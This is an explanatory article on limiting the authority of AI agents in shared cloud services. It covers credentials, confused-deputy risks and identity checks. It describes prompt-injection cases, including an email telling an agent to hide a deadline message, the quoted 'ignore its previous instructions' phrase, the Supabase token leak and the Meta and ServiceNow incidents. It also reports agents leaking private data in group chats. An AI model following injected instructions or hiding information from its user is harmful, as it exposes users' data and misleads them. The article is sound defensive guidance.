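# Least privilege for AI agents that act for low-privilege users in shared cloud services

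## How agents, tenants, roles and prompt injection fit together

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every program and user should have only the access their current task requires. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can search a database, send an email or change a record, whereas a plain chatbot can only write text. For agents, least privilege governs which records they can read and which actions they can take while working for a particular person.

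The rule matters most in cloud services that many organisations share. An accounting service might keep the books of several thousand companies on one system, and a junior clerk at one company might be allowed to see a few hundred invoices. If the service offers that clerk an agent, its developers must decide whether the agent can open only what the clerk can open or everything the service can open. The broader access is simpler to build because one credential works for every customer. It is also dangerous because agents read text that strangers wrote and sometimes follow instructions in it.

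### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a clerk at Alder Foods types "Which invoices from Harlow Supplies are overdue?" into the accounting service's assistant. Several programs handle the request, and they do not all use the same credential (a password, key or signed token that a program presents to gain access).

1. The clerk has already signed in, so the clerk's browser holds a session credential and sends it along with the sentence.
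2. The host program, which is the ordinary software that runs the agent, puts together the model's input: standing instructions from the developers, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the clerk's sentence. The host holds the credentials for the tools. The model gets text and, in a sound design, no credential at all.
3. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names `search_invoices`, with the supplier "Harlow Supplies" and the status "overdue". So far nothing has happened outside the model.
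4. The host reads the request, decides whether to run it, attaches a credential and sends it to the invoice service. A program that allows or refuses tool calls from outside the model is an enforcement point, and this is a natural place for one.
5. The invoice service checks the credential that came with the call and then queries the database, often with a database login of its own.
6. The matching rows go back to the host, which adds them to the model's input. The model either writes an answer for the clerk or writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats.

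Most of what can go wrong depends on whose credential is used in step 4. It may represent the clerk, or it may belong to a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and often carries rights over many users' data. The clerk would normally notice no difference. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be distinct parties. Conventional applications tie a permission to a signed-in user and a particular operation. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents can all come between the request and the action, so the invoice service in step 5 may receive a valid credential but be unable to tell which user the request is for.

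### Tenants, roles and two separate checks

Alder Foods is a tenant, one of many customer organisations whose data sits on the same cloud service. Within a tenant, a role is a named set of permissions. For example, a clerk at Alder Foods can read and enter invoices, while an administrator can also change a supplier's bank details.

Roles are much older than the cloud. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an airline whose reservation agents can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names they can supply. Only a boarding agent can print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline may restrict printing so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

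A clerk can see private information from their own company if the role boundary fails, and another company's books, possibly a competitor's, if the tenant boundary fails. One person can also have different roles at different tenants. A freelance bookkeeper might be an administrator at Alder Foods and a clerk at a bakery that uses the same service. The bookkeeper's entitlement is everything that this identity may read or do at both tenants, which is more than an agent needs for an afternoon's work on the bakery's accounts.

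Two checks enforce these boundaries. Authentication, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorisation means granting access to certain information. For the clerk's question, authentication establishes that the request comes from this clerk, and authorisation establishes that a clerk at Alder Foods may list these invoices. A request that passes the first check can still fail the second. Surapani and colleagues note, for example, that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

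An agent makes authentication harder because the service must establish two identities: the agent's and that of its caller, the user for whom it is acting. If the service authenticates only the agent, it cannot authorise the request correctly, because the correct set of rights depends on who the caller is. The model's decision to call a tool neither authenticates nor authorises the call. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", and that the surrounding system has to authenticate, authorise and enforce.

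### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts where the model will read it, to change what the agent does. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes into a web page, an email or a database record to make an agent that reads it do something its user did not ask for. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this "agent hijacking". In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the developers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers told it never to reveal how prices are set, and a customer who tells it to ignore its previous instructions and explain the pricing.

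*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical indirect attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a different email, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent does both and gives the user a summary that shows no sign of trouble. The scenario came from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. The attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation in advance and knowing which action to aim for, so the success rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

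In the accounting service, Harlow Supplies can write anything in the notes field of an invoice. At step 6, that note goes into the model's input with the amounts and dates.

The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data through one channel. Siu and colleagues write the agent's next action as a sample from the model:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

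Here $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and what the tools returned, and $M_t$ is the agent's stored memory, which includes the developers' instructions. All three influence the same output. Computer processors address a similar problem with a hardware setting that can mark a region of memory as data, so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. Language models have no equivalent. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model to rank some instructions above others gives a separation that is "probabilistic at best".

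Developers also cannot simply forbid agents to follow instructions that they find in data, because a recipe that a user wants followed and the documentation for a tool both consist of instructions. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and causes an action that does not serve the user's task. "Bake at 350°F" in a recipe may come from an unauthenticated source, but it is not an injection if the user asked the agent to follow the recipe. The definition is precise, but applying it requires knowing which input caused an action and whether that action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat both as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate.

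Current models vary widely in how well they resist prompt injection. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose 17 benchmarks include indirect injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, 94.3% of the time.

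Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. For Anthropic's Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. A supplier who sends an invoice every week has many chances to try. In the best result for defenders, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two extra layers switched on, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without those layers, the rate was 3.7%. The result with both layers is impressive, but it covers only the scenarios tested, and a service cannot choose which attacks its customers' suppliers will write.

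### The confused deputy

Programmers had encountered the danger of a program that holds more authority than its user long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Its developers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record statistics about language feature use in the file (SYSX)STAT. Users could separately name a file to receive debugging output.

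The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject SYSX by name, because that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. A rule against (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy wrote that the compiler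 "serves two masters". It carried authority from both Tymshare and the user, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and the user would supply another for the debugging output, so a file name typed by a user would carry no authority.

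An agent that runs on a service account is in the compiler's position. Siu and colleagues state the condition in terms of a set $R$ of permitted pairs, where $(x, y) \in R$ means that $x$ may access $y$. A confused deputy occurs when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

and the agent accesses the target in carrying out the user's request. Their example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, the agent may, and the agent runs the query.

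*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) gives a finer version, in which a privilege is a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user $U$ lacks $(o, r)$, a deputy $D$ has it, $U$ sends $D$ a request, and $D$ executes $(o, r)$ as a consequence. Including the operation helps with cases where a user has some access to a resource but not the access needed for a particular action. For example, if a clerk may read an invoice but not alter it, and the clerk's agent changes the amount at the clerk's request, all four conditions hold.

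The most direct remedy is to make the second clause false by ensuring that the agent holds no privilege that $U$ lacks while it works for $U$. The clerk then can't get more through the agent than the clerk could get alone. But under the definition, $U$ need not be the person at the keyboard. Harlow Supplies also sends the agent a kind of request when it writes in its notes field, and it has far fewer rights at Alder Foods than the clerk has. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. An agent limited to the clerk's rights can still do for the supplier anything that the clerk is allowed to do.

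### Least privilege, complete mediation and reach

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, and two of them are especially relevant here. Least privilege means that every program and every user should run with the fewest rights needed to finish the job. They defended it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and it limits the damage from deliberate attacks in the same way. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because rights can change in the meantime. A service that checks the clerk's role at sign-in and then allows forty tool calls without checking again does not meet this standard.

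The principles depend on each other. If the agent runs on a service account, every call will pass even if the system checks each one. If the agent has a narrow role but some tools skip the check, the role doesn't limit what the agent can do through those tools. A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, covers unclear cases by having the system deny access unless there is a positive reason to grant it.

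The checks have to sit outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Better instructions stop some attacks but not all of them. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long computing tasks with planted instructions. In a subset of cases where attacks often worked, adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, so about one attack in seven still succeeded.

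The aim is therefore to design as if the injection has already worked. Suppose the note on the Harlow invoice lets the attacker choose every tool call from then on. The agent's reach is the set of records those calls could access and actions they could perform. If step 4 uses an unrestricted service account, that reach includes the books of every company on the system. If it uses a credential limited to a clerk's permissions at Alder Foods, with a check on every call, the reach shrinks to a few hundred invoices and whatever a clerk may do with them, which could still include emailing them outside the company.

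## Choosing whose authority the agent acts with

The service's developers decide whose authority the agent acts with when they choose which credentials the host program attaches to its tool calls. The agent can use the rights of a platform-wide service account, of the person who built it, or of its caller. It can also be limited to those of the caller's rights that fall within a maximum the developers set for the agent. The choice determines what the agent can access and do, and it affects what the audit log shows, how much work the setup takes, and whether the agent can run when nobody is signed in.

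### Reach in a helpdesk with 200 tenants

Suppose a helpdesk service has 200 tenants, each with 1,000 customer records. A clerk has read-only access to three tenants and is working on a ticket in one of them. The person who built the clerk's agent administers 20 tenants. Assume that an instruction hidden in the ticket gives an attacker full control of the agent.

| Authority behind the tool calls | Tenants × records | Records within reach | Can the attacker change them? |
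|---|---|---|---|
| Platform service account | 200 × 1,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| Builder | 20 × 1,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Clerk | 3 × 1,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Clerk, in the current tenant only | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 | No |

If the agent uses the clerk's own rights instead of the service account, an attacker loses access to 98.5% of the records and can no longer change any records. Limiting the agent to the current tenant then removes two thirds of the records the attacker can still reach. The first change reduces the attacker's access more and requires no judgement about the task, because the service already stores the clerk's permissions.

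The counts don't reflect how sensitive each record is or where the agent can send what it reads. A read-only agent with an email tool can still leak 1,000 records. The builder's row also doesn't show whether the builder's 20 tenants include all three of the clerk's. If they include only two, the agent can open 18,000 records the clerk isn't allowed to see but can't open 1,000 that the clerk can.

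### Service accounts

An agent that runs on a platform service account is simple to build and can work overnight. An article that the security vendor Wing Security contributed to The Hacker News describes how the permissions of such accounts grow. Organisations want one agent to handle requests from many people, so they give it access to more systems and data than any single user would need. In the article's example, a company gives its marketing agent broad access to customer data. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent why customers leave, and the answer includes sensitive details about specific customers that the employee could not have opened directly. No attack on the agent was involved, and the log lists the queries as permitted actions by the agent, without identifying the employee who asked.

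The people who set up agents often have no training in managing credentials. Token Security found that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots use hard-coded credentials, meaning fixed keys stored in the agent's configuration. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, blames convenience, speed and fragmented ownership. Many builders are business users who understand passwords and keys but not OAuth, the standard protocol for granting a program limited access to an account. Token Security also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used, although their credentials still worked. The company sells products for this problem, so it has an interest in reporting it, but it is easy to see why builders would choose a fixed key that gets a demonstration working quickly.

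Some services must use a service account, for instance because an old database accepts only one login. For such services, *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes a gateway, which is a program between the agent and the services it calls. The gateway identifies the user from the signed-in session, checks whether that user may act through the service account, and only then attaches the credential. Without the check, anyone who could reach the tool would gain the account's full privileges.

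The check controls who may use the account, but not how much they can reach through it. In the proposed design, the service then authorises access to each resource based on the service account's permissions. If the helpdesk's gateway approves the clerk for the platform account, the clerk can still reach 200,000 records through it. A separate service account for each tenant would cut that to 1,000, but would require creating and maintaining 200 accounts.

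### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket can lead to a data leak when a credential is over-privileged. Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers, publishes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that lets a developer's agent query a Supabase database. MCP is a standard way to connect language models to tools.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a set-up in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. A customer has written an instruction into one of them. The agent follows it by reading a private table of access tokens for other services and posting the contents as a new message in the ticket, where the customer can read them.

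The database had row-level security, a feature that filters every query by the identity of the session. But the agent connected with a credential called `service_role`, which bypasses those filters. The agent also read text that customers wrote and could write to a table that customers could see. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

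In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase accepted that connecting an agent to live data without further safeguards exposes the data to leaks. It disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said stays fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. It also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The point about row-level security is technically fair but not very reassuring, because row-level security doesn't restrict a session that is exempt from it.

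The developer who called the agent in the demonstration presumably had the right to read the token table, so giving the agent its caller's rights would not have stopped the attack. Listing tickets requires read access to the ticket table, and limiting the agent to that access would have kept the tokens out of reach.

Some of Supabase's changes tried to make the model behave better. The server now wraps query results in warnings not to follow instructions found in them, and the company experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Other changes limit the credential or the tools. Developers can make the server read-only, confine it to one project or switch off groups of tools. Willison points out that read-only mode would have closed the route by which the tokens reached the attacker. But the agent can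 still read the same records in that mode, and it could leak them through any other tool that sends data out.

These limits are optional. Supabase recommends read-only mode and a single project as the defaults, but a server configured without a project can reach every project in the organisation. Its documentation also tells developers to keep the server away from production data and not to give it to customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. This advice is sound for a programming tool, but a helpdesk agent cannot follow it because its job is to read live records for customers. Supabase offers a separate server for connecting an application's own users. In 2025 it listed this approach, which could reuse existing permissions and row-level security policies, among its planned improvements for that reason.

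### The builder's connections

Agent-building products let an employee make an agent in an afternoon and share it with colleagues. The quickest way to connect the agent to a calendar or database is for the builder to sign in once with their own account. Everyone who uses the agent then acts through that account.

There is a legitimate reason to run an agent with its builder's credentials. Pentyala (2025), in a tutorial for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, describes users who have no access to a company database but need to submit or view certain records in it. The agent can do this for them, but that makes it a confused deputy by design. It is reasonably safe if its only tool performs one narrow operation, such as submitting a form, and much less safe if the tool accepts any query.

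In Copilot Studio, connectors and automated flows use user authentication by default, according to Microsoft, and a security scan warns builders who switch to their own credentials. But the default administrative settings allow this switch, and Microsoft warns that users could then retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. Administrators can block the option. A Microsoft notice republished by the IT services company itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for this control and said that it would be off by default.

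OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes a similar choice. For each connected app, the builder selects either the account of whoever runs the agent or a shared account that belongs to the agent. OpenAI recommends a service account for shared connections, because an agent connected through the builder's personal account may let its users see data and take actions as the builder. Administrators decide which roles may publish such agents.

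In Slack, the workplace chat service, every app connection must be shared. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who invokes the agent. The builder can still choose between a service account and a personal one, but the agent cannot use the caller's own account. Moving an agent from ChatGPT to Slack may therefore change whose authority the agent acts with, even if its instructions and tools stay the same.

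When an agent uses its builder's credentials, the connected app's audit log is misleading as well as incomplete. If the helpdesk clerk asks the agent for a record, the log shows that the builder opened it. OpenAI keeps traces of each agent run and logs of calls to connected apps, so an administrator may be able to work out what happened by matching records from the two systems.

The agent's access also changes with the builder's job. If the helpdesk's builder takes on ten more tenants, the agent can reach 30,000 records instead of 20,000, even though nobody has edited it. If the builder leaves and the company closes their account, the agent stops working.

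### The caller's rights and a ceiling

When the agent acts with the user's rights, each service can apply the permission checks it already has. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* states the rule for an agent working for a user as "inherits, never exceeds". Developers don't have to write a second set of permissions for the agent. If a tenant withdraws the user's access, the agent loses it too, provided the service checks current permissions on each call.

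Having an agent act with each user's own authority is harder to set up than a shared account. Every tool must receive and check the caller's identity, and users may have to sign in separately to each connected service. For example, when an administrator blocks use of the builder's credentials in Copilot Studio, the affected agents start prompting users to sign in to connected services. An older tool that accepts only one fixed key needs a gateway or a rewrite.

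The audit log now names the right person, but it may not show that an agent was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a report from the sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, notes that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own actions. If 800 records are opened in a minute under the clerk's name, an investigator cannot tell whether the clerk ran an export or an injected instruction took over the agent. The report proposes a credential, such as a delegation token, that identifies the user and the agent separately so that the log can record both.

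A ceiling adds a limit that belongs to the agent. Let $E_{caller}$ be the caller's entitlement, written as a set of permitted operations on particular records, and let $C_{agent}$ be the operations that the developers allow this agent to perform for anyone. The agent's authority is then

$$A = E_{caller} \cap C_{agent}$$

Both sets are necessary. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids, and that an operator may expose tools a particular user is not entitled to use. Suppose the helpdesk's ceiling lets the agent read customer records in any tenant but change nothing. That ceiling alone would let the agent read 200,000 records, but only 3,000 of them also fall within the clerk's entitlement. If the ceiling also confines the agent to the tenant the caller is working in, the overlap falls to 1,000.

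The ceiling on the agent's rights helps most when the caller has broad access. If the administrator of 20 tenants opened the same ticket and the agent used all of that administrator's rights, the attacker could read and change 20,000 records. A ceiling of read-only access to the current tenant would limit the attacker to reading 1,000 records, whether the administrator or the clerk opened the ticket. The ceiling would have helped in the Supabase demonstration for the same reason.

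Someone has to set the ceiling on the agent's rights, though, and revise it as the agent gains new tasks. If the ceiling is too low, the agent will refuse actions that users can perform by hand, and they will press the developers to raise it. Developers also disagree about how far below the caller's full rights the ceiling should be. Logs are more useful if they show whether the caller's own limits or the agent's ceiling caused a refusal, because only a refusal caused by the ceiling is a reason to edit the agent.

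### Work that runs when nobody is signed in

An agent that uses only the caller's live session cannot work without a caller. Microsoft warns that when administrators block builder's credentials in Copilot Studio, scheduled and background agents fail because each tool call then requires a signed-in user. Organisations therefore have a practical reason to keep allowing builder's credentials, even if they understand the risks.

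*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* gives an unattended agent a service-account role but denies it anything that depends on a particular user's permissions, because the agent has no user identity to check. At the helpdesk, a nightly job could count each tenant's open tickets but could not read a clerk's private drafts.

Some unattended work begins with a person. In the OpenID Foundation's example, someone assigns an agent to onboard a new employee, which takes days or weeks and involves several internal systems. Credentials that expire with a user's session don't suit such a task. The foundation's report argues that the agent should have its own lasting identity, with authority delegated by the person who started the work. For exceptional steps, such as a signing bonus above the normal limit, the agent can send an approval request to the right person's device and continue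 other work while it waits.

An attacker has more time to exploit a long-lived identity. If the identity is compromised, the report calls for administrators to remove it from every connected system, because cancelling the current credential is not enough.

Developers can also split a large unattended job into separate runs. If the helpdesk's nightly agent processes all 200 tenants in one run on a platform account, an attacker could reach 200,000 records through one malicious ticket. If the host starts a fresh run for each tenant, with a credential for that tenant only and nothing carried over from the previous run, the job still covers every record, but an attacker could reach only 1,000 through each malicious ticket.

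### Agents that several people share

All of these options become harder to apply when several people talk to the agent in one conversation. The OpenID Foundation's report gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, but most members of the channel are not. If the agent uses the officer's rights to look up salaries and posts them, everyone in the channel can read them. This can happen even if every service checks permissions correctly, because the officer is entitled to the data.

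An agent with broad read rights can leak sensitive information even when the model is instructed not to reveal it to the wrong people. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MuPPET* with 562 synthetic workplace conversations. The model spoke for one employee and had notes that mixed that person's preferences with sensitive information, such as a health condition. In one comparison, the researchers told the model which participants should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 26.7% of group conversations, compared with 14.2% when the model was told that only one person would see the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 23.5% and 9.9%. Newer models may leak less often, but nobody in these conversations was trying to trick the model, so even a much lower rate would be poor for access control.

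Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the difficulty in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The usual training format has one "user" role, so messages from an HR director and an engineer arrive in the same role, distinguished only by names in the text. The format doesn't specify who may see which information. The researchers tested 26 models on tasks that included guarding a salary database from unauthorised colleagues, and privacy violations increased as conversations went on.

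The safer rule for anything the agent posts is to read only what every member of the channel may read. For $n$ members with entitlements $E_1$ to $E_n$, the agent's authority to read is

$$A_{read} = C_{agent} \cap E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_n$$

Limiting the agent to records that everyone in a channel can read can make it much less useful. Suppose three helpdesk clerks share a channel, and each tenant has 1,000 records. One clerk covers tenants A, B and C, another covers B, C and D, and the third covers C, D and E. Each clerk can read 3,000 records alone, but the agent can read only the 1,000 belonging to tenant C, which all three cover. If a colleague who covers only A and B joins, no tenant is common to everyone, and the agent can't answer questions about any customer record. In a large channel, a single guest account can have the same effect.

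The overlap is also difficult to compute. The host needs an up-to-date list of members and must find out what each may see in every connected service, and those services may define permissions differently. OAuth was designed for a program that acts for one person. According to the OpenID Foundation's report, there is no standard method for respecting the overlap of several people's permissions, and although finer-grained permission systems can help, every implementation brings complications. Membership also changes after the agent has posted, and new members who can read the channel's history can see answers that the agent chose for a smaller group.

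For actions, the relevant rights are those of the person making the request, within the agent's ceiling. If an administrator asks the agent to close a ticket, it can do so within that ceiling even if other people in the channel could not close the ticket themselves. Only the confirmation that the agent posts has to suit everyone who can read it. A service can use the same distinction to recover some of the lost usefulness by having the agent look up a record with the requester's own rights and send the answer to that person privately. This requires the host to know which member sent the request, and the helpdesk's database cannot identify that member from a connection that everyone in the channel shares.

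## Verifying the user before the agent acts

The limit $A = E_{caller} \cap C_{agent}$ protects users only if the host looks up the right person's entitlement. If the host attaches the wrong identity, every later check will run correctly but use the wrong person's entitlement. For example, if the accounting service mistakes a stranger for the Alder Foods clerk, the stranger gets the clerk's invoices.

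Most people sign in before they open an agent, so the host can take their identity from the session. But some agents have to talk to people who haven't signed in. A support assistant hears from users who have forgotten their passwords, and a chatbot connected to Slack receives messages from Slack accounts that the service must match to its own accounts. Meta failed to verify users correctly in the password case in 2026, as did ServiceNow in the chat case in 2025.

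### Meta's Instagram recovery assistant

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the worldwide release of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would resolve account problems "from start to finish". Meta listed resetting passwords among the assistant's tasks and had begun offering it to some people who could not log in.

By the end of May, hackers were sharing instructions on Telegram, a messaging service, for using Meta's AI assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button for setting a new password.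 The news site TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

The code proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own mailbox. It had no bearing on who owned the Instagram account.

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and came to light on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The true total may be lower, because the real owners may have made some of the password resets that Meta counted. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, the company counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had a password reset through the tool and had probably been entered by an outsider.

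Meta wrote in the notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path meant the system did not check whether the address the person supplied matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address, but it sent a reset link there instead. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* said that some backend checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

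Most reporters wrote that hackers had persuaded Meta's chatbot to give them access to Instagram accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the attack as a prompt injection and, following a security blog, as a confused deputy. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expected many similar tactics to follow and concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this work. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and faulted Meta for letting a support bot skip the entire account recovery process.

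Willison's description fits the evidence best. The attacker made an ordinary request for something the assistant was meant to do, without hiding or overriding any instruction. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model had any information it could use to check the claim of ownership.

Whether Meta is right or the hackers did persuade the model, the missing comparison belongs in the code that issues reset links. With the comparison there, the code would refuse a persuaded model's request to send a link to a stranger's address. Meta promised a fix of this kind before relaunching the tool. Its statement that the tool functioned as intended may be accurate, but it is a weak defence of the design, because a tool that accepts any address a stranger types depends entirely on a check somewhere else.

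Meta said a reset link went to an address that had never been on the account, but reporters said the assistant first added the new address to the account. This difference affects the repair because, if an unverified caller can add an address, checking that the link goes to an address on file won't stop an attacker who has already added their own. A service should therefore require stronger proof of identity to change a recovery address than to use one.

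Sources also disagree about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, on top of the password. Meta wrote that attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. The hackers who released the video agreed, according to Krebs on Security. The Decoder reported that the attack bypassed 2FA entirely, and in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong reports losing a secondary account with 2FA enabled. Engadget later corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) to state that attackers could request resets for accounts with 2FA but did not get into them.

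Meta's version is more likely for this method, since the hackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Wong's loss remains unexplained and may have had another cause. The total of 20,225 doesn't show whether 2FA held, because Meta counted only accounts without it. If 2FA did hold, it was because Instagram's login software required the second proof, and nothing an attacker typed to the assistant could turn that requirement off.

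### Account linking at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large organisations use for IT support and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can order hardware without logging in to ServiceNow. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider use this route to act as any user whose email address they knew.

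Two checks protect such a connection. First, the outside program presents a secret to prove that it is an approved integration. Then account linking matches the person on the outside platform to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's rights from then on.

ServiceNow had added new integrations for AI agents in which both checks were weak. It shipped the same unchanging secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where those integrations were active. Account linking then required only an email address. The service treated the sender as the owner of the matching account, without sending a code to the address or asking for a second factor.

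AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly minor by itself. An attacker could send human support staff a message that appeared to come from an administrator, but the replies went to a preset destination that the attacker did not control.

A built-in agent made the flaw critical. ServiceNow had shipped an example agent for managing records, with a tool that could create a record in any table, including the tables that define users and their roles. An internal chatbot routine could start any active agent that the caller had permission to use, even if the customer had never deployed that agent to a chat channel. Costello, impersonating an administrator, had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. Costello could then log in as that user through the ordinary forgotten-password process.

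Limiting the agent to its caller's rights did not help, because Costello was impersonating an administrator and the agent stayed within that administrator's entitlement. If the agent's ceiling, $C_{agent}$, had covered only opening support tickets, the impersonation would have produced only a ticket in the administrator's name. ServiceNow classed the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*.

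The record-creating tool asked for confirmation before each step. The question went to the preset destination, where Costello could not see it, but Costello could still send an approval, and the agent went ahead. An approval that arrives through the same unverified channel as the request adds no evidence about who is making the request.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the agent. It also gave updates to customers who host their own systems. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026, with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

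AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, warns that customers can recreate the same fault in integrations they write themselves. It recommends requiring a second factor whenever the service links an account. Changing the setting that names the type of linking isn't enough, because the script that performs the linking must also issue the challenge and check the answer. (AppOmni's other ServiceNow finding, on instructions planted in tickets, involves users whom the service has identified correctly.)

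### What a verification has to prove

Meta's system tested whether the caller controlled a mailbox but not whether the mailbox belonged to the account. ServiceNow's tested whether an address belonged to an account but not whether the caller controlled it. Let $F(x)$ be the set of contact channels that the owner of account $x$ registered before the conversation began. A caller $u$ has shown a right to $x$ only if there is some channel $h$ such that

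$$h \in F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad u \text{ controls } h$$

The channel has to be outside the conversation, and can be a mailbox, a phone number, an authenticator app or a device that is still signed in. A name, date of birth or order number typed into the chat could come from anyone who has seen a receipt. Models differ in how readily they accept such claims, but no model can tell from the text alone whether either condition holds.

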